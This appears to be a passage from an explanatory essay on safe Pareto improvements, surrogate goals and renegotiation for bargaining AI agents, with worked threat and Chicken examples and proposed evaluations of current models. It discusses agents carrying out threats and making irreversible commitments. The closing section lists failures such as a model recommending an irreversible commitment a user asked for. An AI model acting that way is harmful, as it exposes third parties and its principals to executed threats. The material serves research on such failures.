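The 46.3% figure is less impressive than it looks, because in 71% of the games it counts, only one player could gain. The other would be no worse off but would have no positive reason to join. The figure also measures how often an improvement is mathematically possible in random games. That doesn't show how often real rivals could use one, because a merger under threat has a particular structure that random payoffs rarely reproduce.

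The running example has no improvement even with payments. The even merger and the merger under threat both produce the full 1.2, but the agents split it differently in each. The theorem on payments rules out an improvement here for much the same reason as before.

The scheme with an outside party works in many more games. In the Chicken example, every outcome except a crash is worth 6 in total, while a crash is worth −18. The drivers can agree never to crash and to pay an outsider 24 whenever their token moves would have meant a crash. They divide the payment so that each ends up with −9, as in a crash, which keeps their incentives the same. Before playing, they sell the right to this payment and share the proceeds. A buyer who thinks each driver has a one-in-six chance of driving straight would value the right at 24/36, or about 0.67. If the buyer pays that much and is right about the odds,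 the drivers' expected total rises from 5.33 to 6, the same as if a crash were impossible.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players can pay any amount, which is a serious limitation for disvalue threats. To reproduce the payoffs of 0.49 and −0.5, A and B would have to merge and pay the outsider 1.21, but the merger is worth only 1.2. With a threat ten times as large, they would owe 10.3. If a harm is worse for B than losing everything, B can't make a payment equal to it. Two lone superintelligences might also have no outsider to trade with.

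### Whether each party would join

An agreement can leave everyone better off than their original strategies would and still fail to attract them. DiGiovanni identifies three reasons why an agent might hold back:

- The other party might join too, but bargain more aggressively because failure is now less painful.
- The other party might stay out and bargain more aggressively against anyone who has joined.
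- The parties might insist on different improvements.

The selection problem arises because A and B must agree on one fallback among many. Many outcomes improve on 0.49 for A and −0.5 for B without leaving either worse off. For example, A could get 1.2 and B 0, or A could get 0.49 and B 0.71. Each agent prefers the fallback that favours it, and if their proposals don't match, A carries out the original threat.

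DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution in which each program announces a set of fallback outcomes it would accept, rather than a single one. If the sets overlap, the players take an efficient outcome from the overlap. Each program can adjust its set after reading the other program, so it can accept a modest fallback against a stubborn opponent without giving up a better result against a flexible one.

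Each player always does at least as well by including certain outcomes in its offer. These outcomes give the other player only its worst payoff in any efficient outcome, or the payoff it was already heading for if that is higher. Such an offer doesn't reward aggression, because the other player could have got at least as much by conceding everything. If both players make the offer, neither ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded.

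One of their examples involves two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both people get 0. The worst efficient outcome for each person is worth 1, so the method guarantees each at least 1. It can't guarantee more, because the assistants may have beliefs that lead each to hold out for its favourite slot.

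In the running example, B gets 0 if it concedes everything, so the method would guarantee B at least 0 instead of −0.5. With a threat ten times as large, B would get at least 0 instead of −9.5. This is the right kind of protection for the worst cases because it removes the part of B's loss that grows with the threat.

The method guarantees A only 0.49, which is what A would get by carrying out the threat, though A might get more. A's cooperation therefore depends on the assumption that players accept additional fallbacks that leave their expected payoff unchanged. This assumption seems reasonable, but a threatener with even a slight reason to carry out the threat, such as a reputation to protect, might reject the fallbacks.

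The guarantee also requires players to believe that offering these fallbacks won't make others bargain harder. DiGiovanni now considers two objections to this assumption. First, agents might base their demands on crude information, such as whether a rival uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and so demand more from every rival that does. Second, one of the programs in the original proof offers its fallback without conditions, which invites exploitation. DiGiovanni thinks making the offer conditional would fix this but hasn't confirmed it.

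The players also have to verify how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents, and they have to commit without knowing what the other has committed to. DiGiovanni mentions unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need the second condition. DiGiovanni also wonders whether players could avoid the first by handing decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal, since rivals would then only have to check the successor's goals.

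### Softer failures and larger demands

Just as people with insurance may take more risks, agents that face a milder outcome if bargaining fails may make larger demands. In the earlier illustration of colliding commitments, each of two evenly matched agents committed to demanding 60% of the merger only about 11% of the time, because a collision would leave both with −0.51. Each could expect to get about 0.587.

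Suppose the agents agree that after a collision, neither will carry out its threat and each will keep its half, worth 0.5. Committing is now better whatever the other agent does, since it yields 0.72 instead of 0.6 if the other waits and 0.5 instead of 0.48 if the other commits. Both agents therefore always commit, the merger always fails, and each gets 0.5. The agreement improves the result of any fixed pair of strategies, but it leaves both agents worse off because it changes the strategies they choose. If they had kept committing 11% of the time under the agreement, each would have expected about 0.599.

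Anyone concerned mainly about the potential victims might still prefer the agreement, since it reduces the chance that a threat is carried out from about 1.2% to zero. But the agents might refuse to join, and then it would protect no one.

DiGiovanni describes two safeguards that an agent might require of its rival before joining:

- **Participation independence.** The rival's demands are the same as they would have been if the agent had not joined.
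- **Foreknowledge independence.** The rival's demands are the same as they would have been if the rival had known in advance that the agent would not join.

In the illustration, an agent that always commits satisfies participation independence. It makes its demand before learning whether the other has joined, so the demand would have been the same either way. But it violates foreknowledge independence, because it would have committed only 11% of the time if it had known in advance that the other wouldn't join.

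For agents that commit simultaneously, participation independence is enough to make joining worthwhile, given the assumptions about beliefs. In the illustration, an agent facing a rival that always commits gets 0.5 by joining and committing, 0.48 by waiting, and −0.51 by committing without joining. It should join, although both agents would be better off if the fallback had never existed. Foreknowledge independence prevents this outcome, but it is hard to check because that requires knowing what an agent would have demanded if its expectations had been different. DiGiovanni says that researchers disagree about whether foreknowledge independence is necessary, and describes both definitions as provisional.

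The threatener has a similar concern, that a softer fallback may make refusals more common. Suppose B concedes to A's threat 90% of the time, giving A an expected payoff of 1.0345. If the parties replace the executed threat with a fallback that gives each of them 0.5, A's expected payoff rises to 1.0355 at the same rate of concession. But B now has much less to fear from refusing, and if it concedes less than about 89.8% of the time, A is worse off than before. When a threat takes few resources to carry out, A gains almost nothing from a softer fallback, so it would join the agreement only if it were nearly certain that B would concede as often as before.

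Vojta Kovarik, who has written a formal critique of surrogate goals, objects that such proposals seem to work because they are framed unrealistically, as a single encounter in which the parties' habits are already fixed. Parties that expect the agreement can adapt to it. For example, a caravan might promise to treat bandits with toy guns exactly as it would treat bandits with real ones. If the bandits switch to toy guns, the caravan has reason to start resisting, and bandits who foresee this will keep their real guns. If the caravan and the bandits each believe they have committed first, the caravan may resist bandits who have brought real guns, which is the outcome the promise was supposed to prevent.

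I think this is the most serious practical objection to the approach.

 

The worry that a softer fallback will make agents bargain harder has less force if an agent commits to a way of bargaining before it learns that the fallback will be available, or if it hands its decisions to a successor that really minds losing what the agreement puts at stake instead of the original target.

### Why choose the improvement over a third option?

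Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the justification for his own proposal. In the 2022 framework, the parties compare telling their delegates to play the original game with telling them to play the improved game. The improved game is better for everyone however the delegates play. But as DiGiovanni explains, this doesn't show that telling them to play it is better than every other instruction the parties could give.

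In Chicken, for example, both drivers may prefer a version with a softened crash to the original game. But one driver may like a third option even more, such as telling its delegate to drive straight whatever happens. If that option was already available, it isn't clear why the original game should be the standard of comparison.

One way to avoid giving any default a special status is to find a change that improves on whatever strategies the parties might have chosen. DiGiovanni and colleagues aim to do this with renegotiation, because a player can add it to any program, including one that always drives straight. Whether each player wants to add it depends on the assumptions about punishment and larger demands.

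### How current models handle the idea

There is little evidence about existing AI systems. In the April 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni's anecdotal impression is that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial context, though they help with some tasks. This impression comes from using the models as assistants, so it doesn't measure how they bargain, and newer models may do better.

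The agenda proposes tests for several kinds of failure:

- A model recommends an irreversible commitment that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement, perhaps because a user asked for one.
- It fails to suggest an improvement where one is clearly advisable.
- It rejects an improvement because it misunderstands the other party's incentives.
- It treats questions that experts dispute as settled.

*Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow for tests that would start with ordinary conversations, then move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents, and then to simulations such as Payne's nuclear crises. It also gives a rough account of which failures count as unambiguous. DiGiovanni concedes that such failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and that results from current models may not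 carry over to future ones.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on the first tests of whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, but gives no figures. It says very limited capacity is holding the work back and announces a four-week online course in August to bring in more researchers.
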